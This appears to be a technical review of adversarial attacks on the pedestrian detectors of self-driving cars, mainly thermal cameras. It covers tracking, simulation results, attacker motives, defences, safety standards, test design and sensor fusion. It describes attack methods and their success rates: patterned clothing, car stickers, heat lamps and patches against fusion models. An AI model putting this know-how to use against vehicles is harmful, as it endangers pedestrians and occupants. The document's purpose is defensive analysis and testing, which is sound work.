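A driving system normally uses several camera images, rather than one, to decide whether to brake. The camera may supply 20 frames a second, and a program called a tracker links the detections from successive frames into one moving object. The tracker predicts where each known object should appear next, often with a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining predictions with imprecise measurements. If the detector draws a box near the predicted place, the tracker updates the object's position and speed; otherwise, it relies on the prediction for a while.

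Trackers commonly use two limits. H is the number of consecutive detections needed to accept a new object, and R is the number of consecutive misses after which the tracker drops it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) give H = 4 and R = 6 for the driving software Baidu Apollo, and H = 3 and R = 5 for Autoware.AI. They also tested a research tracker that keeps an object for 40 missed frames.

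The two-camera clothing had an average success rate of 71 per cent across the five detectors. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance of ten misses in a row would be

0.71¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent

If the frames all failed or succeeded together, the chance of missing all ten would be 71 per cent. Ten frames take half a second at 20 frames a second, and a car at 50 km/h moves only 0.7 metres between frames. Consecutive images are therefore very similar, so the true figure is probably much closer to 71 per cent than to the 3 per cent expected if the frames were independent. The averages that Zhu and colleagues report don't show how long each run of misses lasted.

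Detecting a person once in ten frames may not be enough either. Suppose a car at 50 km/h could first detect an ordinary pedestrian at 42 metres. It would have 1.5 seconds, or 30 frames, before reaching its stopping distance of 21 metres. If the detector finds the wearer in 29 per cent of frames, independently, it is almost certain to do so at least once. But the chance of four detections in a row, which Apollo's setting requires, is only about 13 per cent. If the detector instead succeeded or failed for half a second at a time, with a 29 per cent chance of success each time, the car would have three chances to meet the requirement and a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once. A rule meant to suppress false alarms can therefore discard most of the correct detections that still occur when someone wears the pattern.

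A pedestrian the car is already tracking is harder to hide. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, a 2019 paper on attacking trackers, considers a tracker that keeps an object for 60 missed frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. It argues that a hiding attack would need a success rate of more than 98 per cent, which no earlier attack had approached. That figure is only a rough guide. If the outcome in each frame were independent, even a success rate of 59 in 60 would produce 60 consecutive misses only 36 per cent of the time, while a pattern that failed in clusters of frames could succeed with a lower average rate.

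The same paper also shows that trackers can be attacked directly. Its method misleads the tracker about where an object is heading and needs to fool the detector in only two or three frames on average. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed camouflage pattern on another vehicle shifted the autonomous car's estimate of that vehicle's position by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres as the viewing angle changed. The car braked hard unnecessarily because the other vehicle appeared to be moving into its path. Tracking did not prevent this because the errors looked like smooth movement.

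Flickering detections can also delay braking, even when the system doesn't lose the person completely. Emergency braking often depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the car's closing speed. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) explains that the tracker estimates this speed from successive detections, so unstable detections can disrupt the braking decision. The paper covers lidar attacks, but a tracker that uses thermal detections would have the same weakness.

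### Simulated and real driving tests

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether attacks on visible-light detectors would make a complete driving system break a traffic rule. They put printed patterns on real stop signs, filmed the signs at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often each detector found them. They then used those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's route planner and standard speed control. In ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles an hour (40 to 56 km/h), none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign, although one of the attacks had an average success rate of 71.2 per cent at preventing detection.

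The 71 per cent rate overstates the attack's effect, because the detector, YOLOv2, couldn't find even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4 per cent of the time, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. It is therefore much less surprising that the attack did not affect the car than it would be if the attack had caused all the misses.

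The other attacks mostly failed because they worked at the wrong distances. Under one attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 miles an hour had to brake. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points.

They also simulated a pedestrian in an adversarial T-shirt designed by another group for visible-light detectors. The original shirt caused collisions in 47 per cent of runs and a redesigned one in 82 per cent. These are the collision rates at each speed, averaged over three detectors:

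| Speed | Original T-shirt | Redesigned T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 80% | 97% |

The original shirt never hid its wearer from YOLOv3 at 5 to 10 metres but did so 90 per cent of the time at 25 to 30 metres, so a test only at close range would have missed the effect. However, the collision results include no pedestrian in an ordinary shirt for comparison, so some of the collisions may have happened because the detectors work poorly at long range.

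The simulation also treated every frame as an independent trial. In the stop-sign tests, if an attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time at a given distance, the program randomly deleted 60 per cent of the detections at that distance. Real misses tend to cluster, and long runs of them make a tracker lose an object. The zero violations in the first experiment may therefore understate the risk.

Harder braking made an unmodified attack much less effective. In one set of runs at 35 miles an hour with Apollo's tracking settings, the attack caused violations 20 per cent of the time when the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, and never when it braked at 6.0. The redesigned attack succeeded every time at both braking rates.

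Attacks have succeeded less often on commercial cars than on research detectors. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from best-selling brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect, though an attack that worked on a particular car could work every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

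One likely reason for the low rate is that these cars keep a detected sign and its location in memory until they have passed it, so an attack must succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign. This doesn't apply to pedestrians. A car can't rely on a stored position for someone who is walking, and ordinary tracking usually keeps an unseen object for less than three seconds.

*AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence, retested the redesigned stop-sign attack. In its simulations, an undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose from 20 to 40 km/h. Outdoors, the printed pattern always succeeded at 4 to 8 metres and succeeded 78 per cent of the time at 8 to 12 metres, but it had no effect at 12 to 20 metres. A car at 40 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, so the outdoor result suggests that it would have detected the sign in time. A car at 20 km/h needs only 5 metres and might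 not have detected it in time. Simulated collisions and missed stops therefore do not reliably predict what a printed pattern will do on a road.

Some newer systems plan the car's path directly from camera images, without first producing a list of detected objects. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on four of these planners in simulation. On one recorded drive, the patches raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent, while patches with random textures left collision rates unchanged. The reported rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, so the drive may have contained only a dozen test scenes, in which case the increase was two extra collisions. Over a larger set of drives, the patches raised the share of dangerously close approaches from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent for one planner.

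All these system-level studies used visible-light cameras or lidar, and none of the thermal experiments in the first table connected the detector to a car's brakes. The lamp test comes closest, but the researchers report detection rates without the lamp only at 5 to 12 metres, so the lamp may not have caused some of the misses at the start of the drive.

More realistic tests are scarce for other sensors too. *AD²* (2026) says researchers have done very little work on attacks in which each driving decision affects what the car sees next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for such tests on physical vehicles, and Aaryan and Zhou list evaluation on real automotive systems as an open problem for thermal attacks. A real vehicle may also have lidar and radar, which give it another chance to detect the person.

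### Who has a reason to attack

A deliberate attack using patterned clothing is unlikely, because the wearer would be the one in danger. A more plausible case is a person who wears the clothing to avoid surveillance cameras and then crosses a road at night. The car's detector might also miss them if it resembles the one the pattern was designed to fool.

Someone who puts stickers on another person's car endangers its occupants and anyone who drives into it. The attacker needs access to the car and must leave conspicuous metal film on it, which the owner could notice and investigators could recover. The tests covered stationary cars at close range, so the stickers would probably matter only if the owner stopped somewhere dangerous.

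The heat lamp is the most worrying of the five attacks because someone can use it to endanger strangers while staying safe. One lamp can also affect every vulnerable camera that passes, whereas a coat hides only one person.

An attacker who wants to cause a crash has easier methods that also work on the many cars without thermal cameras. A heat source might appeal to someone who wants to disrupt a particular robotaxi company, especially by creating false obstacles that make its vehicles brake. But it could be traced if the vehicle kept a thermal recording, where it would be among the brightest objects.

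The evidence in these studies comes from staged tests and simulations rather than crashes on public roads. Crash records would be a poor guide to how often such attacks happen, because few vehicles have thermal cameras and an investigator without the original thermal images could easily mistake an attack for an ordinary detection failure.

### Camouflage by accident

People can also become harder to detect unintentionally, for instance by wearing thickly insulated or metallised clothing. Suppose the outside of a coat is at 15 °C on a night when everything around it is at 5 °C. The coat would appear to be at about 14 °C if its emissivity were 0.9, but only about 6 °C if its emissivity were 0.1. With the low-emissivity coat, the wearer's torso would almost merge with the background, although their face and hands would still look warm.

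The best evidence on insulation comes from control garments in the attack studies. In the 2022 experiments by Zhu's group, fully insulated clothing weakened detection noticeably more than ordinary clothing did. In the 2026 coat study by Zhu and colleagues, randomly placed insulation roughly tripled the miss rate. Those arrangements weren't designed to fool a detector, so they are a rough model of clothing that happens to insulate unevenly. But aerogel insulates exceptionally well, so an ordinary winter jacket would probably have a smaller effect.

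Metal film had much less effect when its arrangement was random. In the two-camera tests, the thermal detector missed people wearing a random pattern of fabric and film no more often than people in ordinary clothes, so scattered reflective panels may have little effect. The test garments were only partly metallic, and a fully metallised cape or emergency blanket could still cause missed detections.

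Warm surroundings reduce pedestrians' thermal contrast, whatever they wear. This is probably part of why the thermal detector in Chen, Shi and colleagues' tests missed about three times as many pedestrians by day as at night. On a hot afternoon, the visible-light camera can compensate. A hot night is potentially worse, because that camera has little light and the road may still be warm.

Thermal detectors can still work on warm nights. Before switching on their lamp, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested detectors in night scenes averaging 26 to 28 °C, and the detectors missed almost no pedestrians at close range. Small temperature differences may matter more at braking distance, where a person covers far fewer pixels.

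The main argument for treating accidental camouflage as the larger risk is that it is much more common. Suppose that one pedestrian in ten wears clothing that raises the chance of a miss by 5 percentage points, and that an adversarial coat raises it by 60. One pedestrian in 120 would then have to wear the adversarial coat to cause as many extra misses. The one-in-ten and 5-point figures are invented, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off, since hardly anyone wears adversarial clothing. Hot exhausts add to the accidental risk because they can dim pedestrians as the lamp does.

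Accidental misses are more likely than deliberate ones to be brief and to affect only one sensor. A winter coat doesn't hide its wearer from a visible camera, while the two-camera clothing is designed to fool both visible and thermal cameras. An attacker can also choose a dark road where the other sensors are weak. Developers can find common failures in ordinary driving data and train the detector on them, but they may never encounter a computed pattern until someone uses it.

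Accidental camouflage probably causes more missed pedestrian detections today than deliberate attacks do, mainly because such attacks must be very rare. Its frequency doesn't make it more dangerous in any single encounter, and on the available evidence, a pedestrian in a thick coat is still much easier to detect than one standing near a heat lamp.

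## Hardening the thermal detector and testing it before sale

Developers can make a detector harder to fool by cleaning each image before it reaches the network or by training the network on attacked images, but results from the attackers' own tests are discouraging. Zhu and colleagues tried five defences against their car stickers in simulation. The stickers still succeeded in 88.83 to 94.81 per cent of cases, compared with 96.31 per cent with no defence. With the best defence, the detector found about one car in nine, up from one in 27. Zhu and colleagues report that the two-camera clothing succeeded at least 70 per cent of the time against eight defences. That test was probably digital, since the real clothing averaged only 71 per cent with no defence.

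A team presenting an attack has little reason to spend months tuning a defence against it. Both teams tried adversarial training, pixel masking, bit squeezing, JPEG compression and total variation minimisation, and the clothing team also tried three programs that search for patches (PAD, NAPGuard and Jedi). All of these were developed for ordinary colour images, and defences adapted to thermal images have done considerably better, at least in their developers' tests.

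### Compressing, smoothing and masking

The simplest defences try to destroy the pattern while leaving the person recognisable. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Bit squeezing reduces the number of shades of grey, spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with a typical value from its neighbourhood, and pixel masking blanks out some of the pixels. Total variation minimisation looks for a new image z that stays close to the original x but has smaller jumps between neighbouring pixels. In its basic form it minimises

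Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ Σ |zᵢ − zⱼ|

The second sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels, and a larger λ gives a smoother image.

These methods work best against faint noise that depends on exact pixel values. A thermal pattern usually consists of a few large, even areas, which these methods don't remove. For example, if a coat has a shade of 150 and its cold squares have a shade of 60, reducing 256 shades to 8 puts the coat in band 4 and the squares in band 1 (counting from 0), so the pattern remains.

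*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) tested the five image-cleaning methods and its own defence, DIFFender, on thermal images. The test used 128 images of pedestrians whom the detector had originally found with high confidence. The table shows how often YOLOv3 then missed them with each of two simulated patches and with no patch.

| Defence | Insulating patch | Unified visible-thermal patch | No patch |
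|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| Pixel masking | 82.0% | 78.1% | 0.8% |
| Bit squeezing | 82.8% | 70.3% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 83.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |
| Spatial smoothing | 83.6% | 78.9% | 0.8% |
| Total variation minimisation | 73.4% | 50.0% | 10.2% |
| DIFFender | 14.8% | 10.2% | 7.0% |

Total variation minimisation was the most effective of the older methods, but it made the detector miss one in ten people who had no patch. Smoothing strong enough to weaken a patch probably weakens the outline of a person too.

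### Finding the patch and painting over it

The DIFFender defence uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. It marks the areas where the model's versions of an image differ most, and the model then repaints them to match their surroundings. The original version, built for colour images, made YOLOv3 miss 42.2 per cent of unpatched pedestrians in thermal images. Adapting the model to thermal images with ten examples and tuning the defence on eight attacked images lowered that figure to 7.0 per cent.

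The defence also worked on photographs of a real patch. The patch's success rate fell from 76.6 to 19.5 per cent in front views and from 53.9 to 28.9 per cent in views from 30 degrees to the side.

Whether this would make a road safer depends on how many people wear patches. In the simulated test with the insulating patch, DIFFender recovered 69.6 of every 100 pedestrians with a patch and lost 7.0 of every 100 without one. If p is the share of pedestrians wearing the patch, the defence helps more people than it harms only when

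69.6p > 7.0(1 − p), or p > 0.09

That is about one pedestrian in eleven, far more than any real street will have. A developer could avoid most of the harm by running the detector on both the original and the repaired image and keeping any box found in either, but this would take more computation and produce more false detections.

Speed is another obstacle. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on colour images, using 94 patches against 11 detectors. The table gives the average precision for people wearing a patch, averaged over the detectors, and the time each defence took per image. The last column shows how far a car at 50 km/h would travel in that time.

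| Defence | Average precision | Time per image | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | – | – |
| NutNet | 0.77 | 0.07 s | 1 m |
| PAD | 0.76 | 32 s | 446 m |
| NAPGuard | 0.76 | 0.46 s | 6 m |
| Jedi | 0.59 | 3.4 s | 47 m |
| DIFFender | 0.56 | 12 s | 170 m |

Faster hardware would shorten these times, but PAD and DIFFender would need to run hundreds of times faster to keep up with a camera supplying 20 frames a second. NutNet is already close to that speed. NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet was best at restoring detection, so Zheng and colleagues warn against judging a defence by how many patches it finds. A carmaker should ask its supplier how many people the detector finds with the defence running.

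Thermal patterns pose a further problem for patch finders, because several of them look for unusually busy texture and a cold block on a coat has hardly any. *Thermal Topology Collapse*, which describes the universal cold patches, tested a defence that removes and repaints suspicious areas, but the simulated attack still succeeded 66.09 per cent of the time, down from 86.21 per cent. A full garment is harder to defend against, because a program that removes the whole pattern also removes most of the person and has to estimate what was underneath.

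### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. At each step, the training program looks for the change to an image that would do most damage, then adjusts the network to reduce that damage:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ) ]

Here x is a training image, δ is a change to it within set limits, θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and the loss measures how wrong the output is. The limits on δ matter because a network trained against faint noise over the whole image has not been trained against a cold patch on someone's chest.

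The earliest defence built specifically for thermal patches uses a version of this idea that needs less computation. In *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) pasted random patches into training images without computing any attack. Some patches were blank, some were filled with noise and some inverted the shades of the image beneath. The researchers also trained the detector to report patches as a separate class of object.

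This raised YOLOv5's average precision from 0.36 to 0.76 against the HOTCOLD attack and from 0.50 to 0.91 against patches with a computed shape and position. Training took no longer than usual, and precision on unattacked images rose from 0.92 to 0.94. Strack and colleagues conclude that thermal patches are less effective than earlier work had suggested. One of them, Yinqiang Zheng, had also worked on HOTCOLD, so the test wasn't fully independent of the attackers. The main test set had only 84 images, all the patches were digital, and none of them covered a whole garment.

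*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found, using colour images, that a detector trained only on small patches did poorly against whole patterned garments. Doubling the size of the training patches made it do worse, perhaps because they hid too much of the person for the network to learn from. The researchers instead combined small, strong patches with very faint changes to the entire image. Their method divides each patch into squares and keeps the half of them to which the detector is most sensitive.

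The resulting Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 0.60 and 0.56 against two printed clothing patterns, even when the attack took the defence into account. For one pattern, this was 0.30 better than the best earlier defence. Xiaolin Hu worked on *PBCAT*, the car stickers and the two-camera clothing, but *PBCAT* isn't among the eight defences tried against the clothing in 2026. For adversarial training, the 2026 study cites a 2015 paper on faint noise in image classifiers. If the team trained its detectors that way, the result is weak evidence of how well training on garment patterns could work.

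A thermal defence from 2026 shows how much the choice of training attack can matter. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, start from the observation that the brightness of people, cars and background changes with the weather, but their order often stays the same. During training, their method compares the order implied by the detector's output with the true order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

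ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of classes and d is the difference between a class's two ranks. If the true order is background, car, person and the detector's output swaps the last two, ρ falls from 1 to 0.5. The program then gives that image more weight, especially if the order of those classes rarely changes in the training data.

On one set of street images, faint digital noise reduced the mean average precision of an ordinary YOLOv8 from 0.82 to 0.12. The new method kept it at 0.70 under the same attack but lowered it to 0.74 on clean images. The gain was much smaller against a simulated insulating patch, which still succeeded 65.63 per cent of the time, about 6 percentage points less than with an older form of adversarial training.

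Zhao and colleagues trained the detector on faint noise, which probably explains much of the difference. Their physical reasoning also assumes that an attack is too weak to reverse the order of brightness, but a cold patch can reverse it if it makes a person darker, on average, than the road.

### When the attacker adapts

A defence that stops existing patterns may fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker takes the defence into account when computing a new pattern. Zheng and colleagues found in their colour benchmark that adaptive attacks can get past many existing defences. The DIFFender study tested adaptive attacks on an image classifier using colour photographs. Under one of them, the classifier was correct on 0.4 per cent of images with JPEG compression as the defence and 88.3 per cent with DIFFender, partly because the random steps in a diffusion model make it harder to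 calculate a way around the defence. The thermal tests of DIFFender did not include an adaptive attack.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* reports a rare adaptive test on thermal images. Retraining YOLOv3 on images containing the paper's cold blocks reduced the attack's success rate from 86.21 to 28.16 per cent, and recomputing the pattern against the retrained detector raised it only to 36.89 per cent. Researchers presenting an attack have no motive to exaggerate a defence against it, so this is fairly good evidence that training on the right kind of pattern helps.

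The attack's success rate may still overstate the protection. The attackers used only the detector's confidence scores and a short search that, in a separate test, beat random guessing by 7 percentage points. Someone with full access to the network could probably find a better pattern. The success rate also counts only people the detector finds without the pattern, so it wouldn't show whether retraining had made the detector worse at finding ordinary pedestrians.

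Retraining can't undo a heat lamp's dimming, which needs the repairs to camera processing described earlier.

### Who has to test for this

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, a subject known as safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A detector that misses someone in a heavily insulated coat may be working as designed, but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Developers following the standard identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from those they know about and look for others. The standard clearly applies to accidental camouflage and to a hot exhaust that dims the rest of the image.

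It is less clear whether the standard covers deliberate camouflage, because its scope excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers those threats to the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from design to disposal. Developers list what needs protecting, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the possible harm and how feasible the attack is. They then decide whether to reduce the risk, avoid it, share it or accept it.

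This process can cover an attack that uses a patterned coat, because the standard defines a threat by the loss of a property such as data integrity, and an attacker can corrupt a vehicle's data about the road without touching the vehicle. But the standard specifies how to assess risks and leaves the choice of attacks to the developer. A company could decide that the coat is too difficult to make, accept the risk and never test against one on a track.

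Compliance with both standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. **UN Regulation 155** is binding in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. Manufacturers must show an approval authority that they manage cybersecurity risks, and must test whether their protective measures work. An annex lists threats they must consider, including manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The annex gives the example of a magnet used to disturb a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk.

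An adversarial coat alters the information a thermal camera collects, so there is a good case that the regulation covers it. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the coat does not alter any component, so an approval authority could decide either way.

The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155, but NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance is more explicit and includes modified road signs among its examples of sensor manipulation. Modifying a sign changes an object in the scene without touching the vehicle, so the same reasoning should extend to a coat or a sticker. The pedestrian tests in FMVSS 127, the agency's binding rule on automatic braking, use only ordinary targets.

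Accidental camouflage seems to fall under ISO 21448, and deliberate camouflage under ISO/SAE 21434 and probably also Regulation 155. The danger is that a carmaker's safety team leaves patterned clothing to its cybersecurity team, which is busy with networks and software updates. Aaryan and Zhou still list standards-ready threat analysis as an open problem for thermal sensing. However, both teams could use the same track tests, because the wearer's intent doesn't affect whether the detector fails.

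### What a useful test would contain

Yong and colleagues propose a standard set of measurements to make thermal attacks easier to compare. A common benchmark would help developers choose a detector, but approving a vehicle requires testing the whole car.

That test needs controls. The same target should appear at the same place, on the same evening, in ordinary clothing, in plain insulation, in a random arrangement of the patterned material and in the computed pattern. If the car also fails with plain insulation, the maker has an everyday safety problem. The target should be a dummy, since nobody should stand in front of a car that may not brake, and it should be heated, since an unheated dummy would soon be close to air temperature.

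Tests should use the car's own thermal camera with factory settings, because many attack studies used handheld or laboratory cameras, whose resolution and image processing can differ from those of an automotive model. The car should also be moving, with its detector, tracker and brakes connected. Movement can blur the images, and hardening can make a detector worse at handling blur. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, blurring reduced an ordinary YOLOv8's score to 0.57, while a version with an older form of adversarial training scored 0.44 and their own method scored 0.52.

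Each run should begin well beyond the stopping distance. A car at 50 km/h on a wet road needs about 31 metres to stop, so 60 metres would be a sensible starting distance. The most useful measurement is the distance at which the car first tracks the person reliably. If that distance falls from 45 metres in ordinary clothes to 35 in the patterned coat, the pattern has worked but the car can still stop in time, whereas a fall to 25 metres would leave it too little room.

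A separate team with full access to the finished detector should then recompute the pattern against it and repeat the test. Each major software update would need another round, because a new detector can remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones.

The number of runs matters more than the number of images. If a car fails in 5 per cent of encounters, the chance that it passes n independent runs is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 59. So 59 runs without a failure would support the claim that the failure rate in those conditions is below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 per cent at the same confidence would take 299 runs without a failure.

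Testing four kinds of clothing on dry and wet roads, with 59 runs for each combination, requires 472 runs. At ten minutes each, these would take about ten eight-hour nights on a test track.

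## Checking the thermal camera against other sensors

Some patterns will get past even a well-trained thermal detector. A vehicle with lidar or radar can compare the thermal camera's results with measurements that don't depend on heat. How much this helps varies with the weather and how the software combines the sensor data.

### What lidar and radar measure

Lidar times the reflections of near-infrared laser pulses. A reflection that arrives after t seconds comes from an object at a distance of

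d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. A delay of 200 nanoseconds corresponds to 30 metres. Pulses sent in many directions produce a point cloud, a set of points with three coordinates each, and a neural network looks for clusters shaped like people or cars.

Thermal patterns hardly change the distances that lidar measures. The metal film on the two-camera clothing made by Zhu and colleagues is well under a millimetre thick. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on cameras and lidar with a random lidar error of about 2 centimetres, which would hide such a small difference. Insulation is thicker, but it alters the wearer's outline no more than a winter coat does. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) make the same point about stickers and paint, which change an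 object's texture but not its shape and so barely affect a point cloud.

Metal film could still cause some gaps in the lidar data. It reflects laser light like a mirror, so a pulse that strikes it at an angle may not return to the sensor. But the wearer's face and hands, and the cloth between the pieces of film, would return points.

Automotive radar transmits radio waves a few millimetres long. It measures an object's distance, its direction and its speed towards or away from the car, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, explain in a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle sensors. The speed comes from the Doppler effect, a change in the frequency of the echo:

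Δf = 2v / λ

A person walking towards a stationary car at 1.4 metres per second shifts the frequency of a radar signal with a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres by about 720 hertz. Dry cloth lets most of the radio waves through, and the body behind it reflects them, so the temperature of a coat doesn't affect the echo. Metal film reflects radio waves strongly and could make the echo stronger or weaker, depending on which way the film faces.

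### Fog, sparse points and clutter

Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest both sensors as checks on a thermal image but warn that fog and rain scatter and absorb lidar pulses. Suppose only 5 per cent of light gets through 100 metres of fog. A lidar pulse travels that far to reach a pedestrian 50 metres away and return. The pedestrian's heat travels only 50 metres to a thermal camera, so about 22 per cent would get through even if the fog weakened it as much as the laser light. Fog droplets also reflect some laser light straight back, which adds false points near the car.

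A lidar's point cloud gets sparser with distance in any weather. If a lidar has 32 beams about 1.3 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring beams are 34 centimetres apart at 15 metres, and about five of them hit an adult. At 39 metres, roughly the stopping distance from 45 miles an hour on a dry road, the beams are 89 centimetres apart and only two hit the same person. Li and colleagues limited their tests to 15 metres partly because sparse points weaken detectors beyond that distance even without an attack. A lidar with more closely spaced beams would do better.

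Radar works better in fog, but the shapes it detects often can't be used to distinguish a person from a signpost or a bin. Speed makes a moving pedestrian easier to pick out, except when the person crosses the road at a right angle. Apart from the swinging arms and legs, the body then moves neither towards nor away from the radar, so it can look much like a stationary object.

Radar can also miss weak echoes, because it discards any echo below a threshold, usually set as a multiple of the background noise. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* that a high threshold loses real objects, while a low one makes the car brake for trees and lamp posts. In a simple model, the chance that random noise exceeds k times its average is e⁻ᵏ. If the radar checks 100,000 combinations of distance and direction in each measurement,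 a threshold of 10 times the average lets through four or five false echoes per measurement. Raising the threshold to 14 times the average reduces this to about one false echo every 12 measurements, but also discards some echoes from pedestrians, who reflect much less than cars.

### Rules for deciding when to brake

With three sensors, a car could brake when any one of them reports an obstacle, when at least two do, or only when all three do. The choice matters for the two-camera clothing, which the visible detector misses in 61.2 per cent of images and the thermal detector in 64.4 per cent. Both detectors miss the wearer in about 39 per cent of images if the misses are independent, or in 26 to 61 per cent depending on how far they overlap.

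A third sensor, such as a lidar, might miss 5 per cent of pedestrians whatever they wear (a hypothetical figure). If its misses are independent of the cameras', all three sensors fail together in 0.39 × 0.05, or about 2 per cent of cases. Allowing for the unknown overlap between the cameras' misses gives a range of 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. If the lidar tends to fail in the same scenes as the cameras, the figure could be higher, but it can't exceed the lidar's own 5 per cent.

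To compare how often the car would brake falsely, suppose that each sensor reports a false obstacle in one of every 10,000 checks on an empty road, that the errors are independent, and that the car checks once a second.

| The car brakes when | Misses, ordinary clothing | Misses, two-camera clothing | False braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports a person | 0.05% | 2% | About once an hour |
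| At least two report a person | 2% | 42% | About once in 9,000 hours |
| All three report a person | 24% | 87% | Practically never |

A majority vote, in which the car brakes only if at least two of the three sensors detect a pedestrian, misses 2 per cent of ordinary pedestrians and almost never causes unnecessary braking. It gives very little protection against the clothing, which often prevents two of the sensors from detecting the wearer, so that a lidar detection alone does not trigger braking. Braking when any single sensor detects a pedestrian protects the wearer far better, but it causes an unnecessary emergency stop every hour, which passengers would not accept.

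A car could slow gently when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard when two do, or it could act on a single sensor's report only if it persists for several checks. The rates in the table apply to single images, but real misses and false reports both tend to last for several frames, so a developer would have to measure the rates on the road.

### Letting a learned model decide

Many systems have no such explicit rule and instead use a neural network that learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor. Cao and colleagues note that this can be more accurate than a hand-written rule because the network can combine the data in greater depth. Hand-written rules are easier to inspect, and engineers can build fixed safety requirements into them. The developer of a learned model still sets a confidence threshold, and raising it reduces false braking but increases the number of people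 missed. However, the developer can't tell from the threshold what will happen when one sensor fails.

A network may learn to depend heavily on one sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five models, two of them object detectors, that combine a visible camera with radar. They corrupted one sensor's data at a time. The table shows mean average precision, with separate starting scores for the camera and radar tests.

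| Model | Strong blur in the front camera | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | 0.363 to 0.272 | 0.380 to 0.370 |
| CRN | 0.473 to 0.353 | 0.575 to 0.559 |

Intact radar data did not make up for the blurred images. The failure was probably worse than the one-quarter drop in scores suggests, because the team blurred only the front camera, one of six on the car. Most of the strong attacks lowered the scores to nearly the same level, so the remaining score may have come largely from the other five cameras.

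Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how such models combine the data. The software usually finds candidate objects in the camera image and keeps only the radar measurements that match them. If it misses a pedestrian in the image, it therefore discards the radar data on that person, even if the echo is clear. Zhu, Miao and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, which they call cascaded fusion, in which the software uses one sensor to select regions of interest and examines the other sensors' data only there. If that first sensor were a thermal camera, a coat that hid its wearer from thermal detection could also cause the software to ignore the lidar data on the wearer.

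An attacker can also exploit a learned model through just one sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked five camera-lidar models with patches that affected only the camera data, and mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353.

Li and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they designed a digital pedestrian to fool a camera detector alone, a separate camera-lidar model missed it 23 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for an ordinary figure. The results probably differ because the 2023 patches were computed against the combined models themselves. A thermal pattern computed for a thermal detector may likewise do little to a network that combines thermal images with lidar, but one computed for that network could do much more. The thermal experiments described so far didn't test either case.

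### The problem of trust at night

At night, driving software often has to rely on the thermal camera over the visible-light one, so it loses a way to check thermal detections. Aaryan and Zhou point out that a missing detection in a dark colour image is not evidence that a thermal detection is false.

Probability theory makes their point precisely. Each sensor's result changes the odds that a person is present. If a sensor detects a share D of real people and reports a false person in a share F of empty scenes, the odds are multiplied by

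D / F when it reports a person, and (1 − D) / (1 − F) when it doesn't.

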